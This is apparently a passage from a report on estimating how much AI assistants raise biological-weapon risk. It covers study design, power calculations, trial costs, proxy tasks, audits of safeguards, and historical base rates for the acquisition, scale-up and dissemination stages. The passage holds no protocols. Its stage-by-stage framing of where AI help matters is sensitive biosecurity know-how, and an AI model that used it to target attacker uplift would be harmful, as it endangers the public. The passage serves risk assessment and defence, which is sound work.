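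*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of safeguards on biology assistants, is a good model for stating limits. It defines "uplift" as a change in benchmark results between two kinds of access, lists real-world outcomes as "not measured", and says it makes no claim about reducing biological risk. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend separating early warning signs from confirmed findings. In their study, the instructions in plans written with AI sometimes received expert-level ratings for several weapon types, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The ratings did not establish uplift, though they could justify further testing.

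*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift measured in written tests, computer-based analyses and laboratory work, and recommends reporting results separately for different user groups. An estimate that combines several kinds of study should therefore label each stage's ratio with the kind of study and participant it came from.

Full disclosure is a security risk because a detailed table could reveal where AI helps an attacker most. A developer could instead publish the method and the broad range, and give the stage values to independent reviewers, who can substitute their own and report how much the risk estimate changes.

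### Choosing the next study

Murray and colleagues suggest using a risk model to find where another evaluation would have the greatest effect. In the worked example, that would be scale-up. Its ratio could be as high as 5, and it accounts for 46% of the range on a log scale, compared with 34% for dissemination and 20% for acquisition.

The width of the range is only a rough guide to a study's value, because a study is most useful when its result could change a decision. With a fivefold threshold, a trial that found a ratio of 2.5 at scale-up or dissemination would be enough to show that the threshold had been crossed. No result for acquisition alone could show this, because the success rate at that stage can at most double.

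Ruling out a crossing would take more work. Even if a trial showed that AI gave no help at scale-up, the upper ratio would still be 2 × 2 × 3.33 = 13. Someone would have to measure both scale-up and dissemination and find that their ratios multiplied to less than 1.25. Acquisition could then remain untested, because doubling its success rate would not bring the total to five.

The example treats the laboratory ratio as exact, but in practice it is uncertain. The 95% interval for Hong and colleagues' primary result spans a factor of 11, while the full range of possible values at scale-up spans a factor of 5. Another laboratory trial might therefore reduce the uncertainty more than a first trial of an untested stage, and it would be much easier to run.

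A trial's design matters as much as its size. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could swing a result when so few people finish all three core tasks. Differences are easier to detect on single tasks, where success rates are closer to 50%. With about 76 people per group and a one-sided test at the 5% level, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, a ratio of 1.4. If the starting rate were 6.6%, the rate would have to reach about 20%, a ratio of 3, for the same trial to have the same chance of detecting the rise. But a single task is a less direct measure of success over the whole sequence.

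METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money, since the trial occupied four people for over a year. It puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. It recommends running such trials about every six months, and testing several models in each because adding a model costs little once the participants are in place.

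### Evidence that could stand in for the missing trials

**Harmless proxy tasks** suit scale-up best. People with and without AI could try to solve the problems that arise when a safe, ordinary process moves to a larger volume. The study could measure how often the AI finds the cause of a problem and how often people follow its advice correctly. It would miss the effects of working in secret with poor equipment and dangerous material.

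Even an inconclusive proxy study can be useful if researchers closely observe how participants use the AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had too few participants for a statistically significant result, but its researchers identified several points in the exchange between person and AI where controls might limit misuse without blocking legitimate work. Such observations would help an expert panel judge how far a model's test performance translates into success for the people using it.

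**Authorised audits of safeguards** are more relevant to acquisition. With a supplier's or developer's consent, testers could measure how often its checks stop the people they are meant to stop. Anterola and colleagues want similar audits of identity checks, monitoring and account security for their cyber model, and warn that some of the necessary figures may not be publicly available. An audit measures the barrier, so to measure uplift it would also have to compare testers who have AI with testers who don't. Organisations that agree to an audit may also be more careful than those that refuse, which would make acquisition look harder than it is.

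Audits and proxy tasks both need an institution with legal authority and secure facilities. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, so it would be a good place for these studies. It might test models made by the companies that fund it, which would be a reason to publish the protocols in advance.

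**Historical cases** can show where past attempts failed, which is evidence about baselines. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks also sets an upper bound on how high the overall risk could have been. If no attack of a given kind has succeeded in $T$ years and the annual rate was constant, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about $3/T$, or 6% a year after 50 years.

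That limit is far above both of Righetti's central estimates for lone attackers, 0.15% a year without AI and 1.0% with it. Ruling out even the higher estimate would take about 300 years without a successful attack. The limit also applies to successes per year, not to the chance that an attempt succeeds, so it provides little information about stages that almost nobody has reached, most clearly dissemination. A realistic proxy for dissemination would come too close to weapons testing, and an audit of suppliers would not cover it, so estimators will probably have to keep relying on expert judgement and a few old cases.
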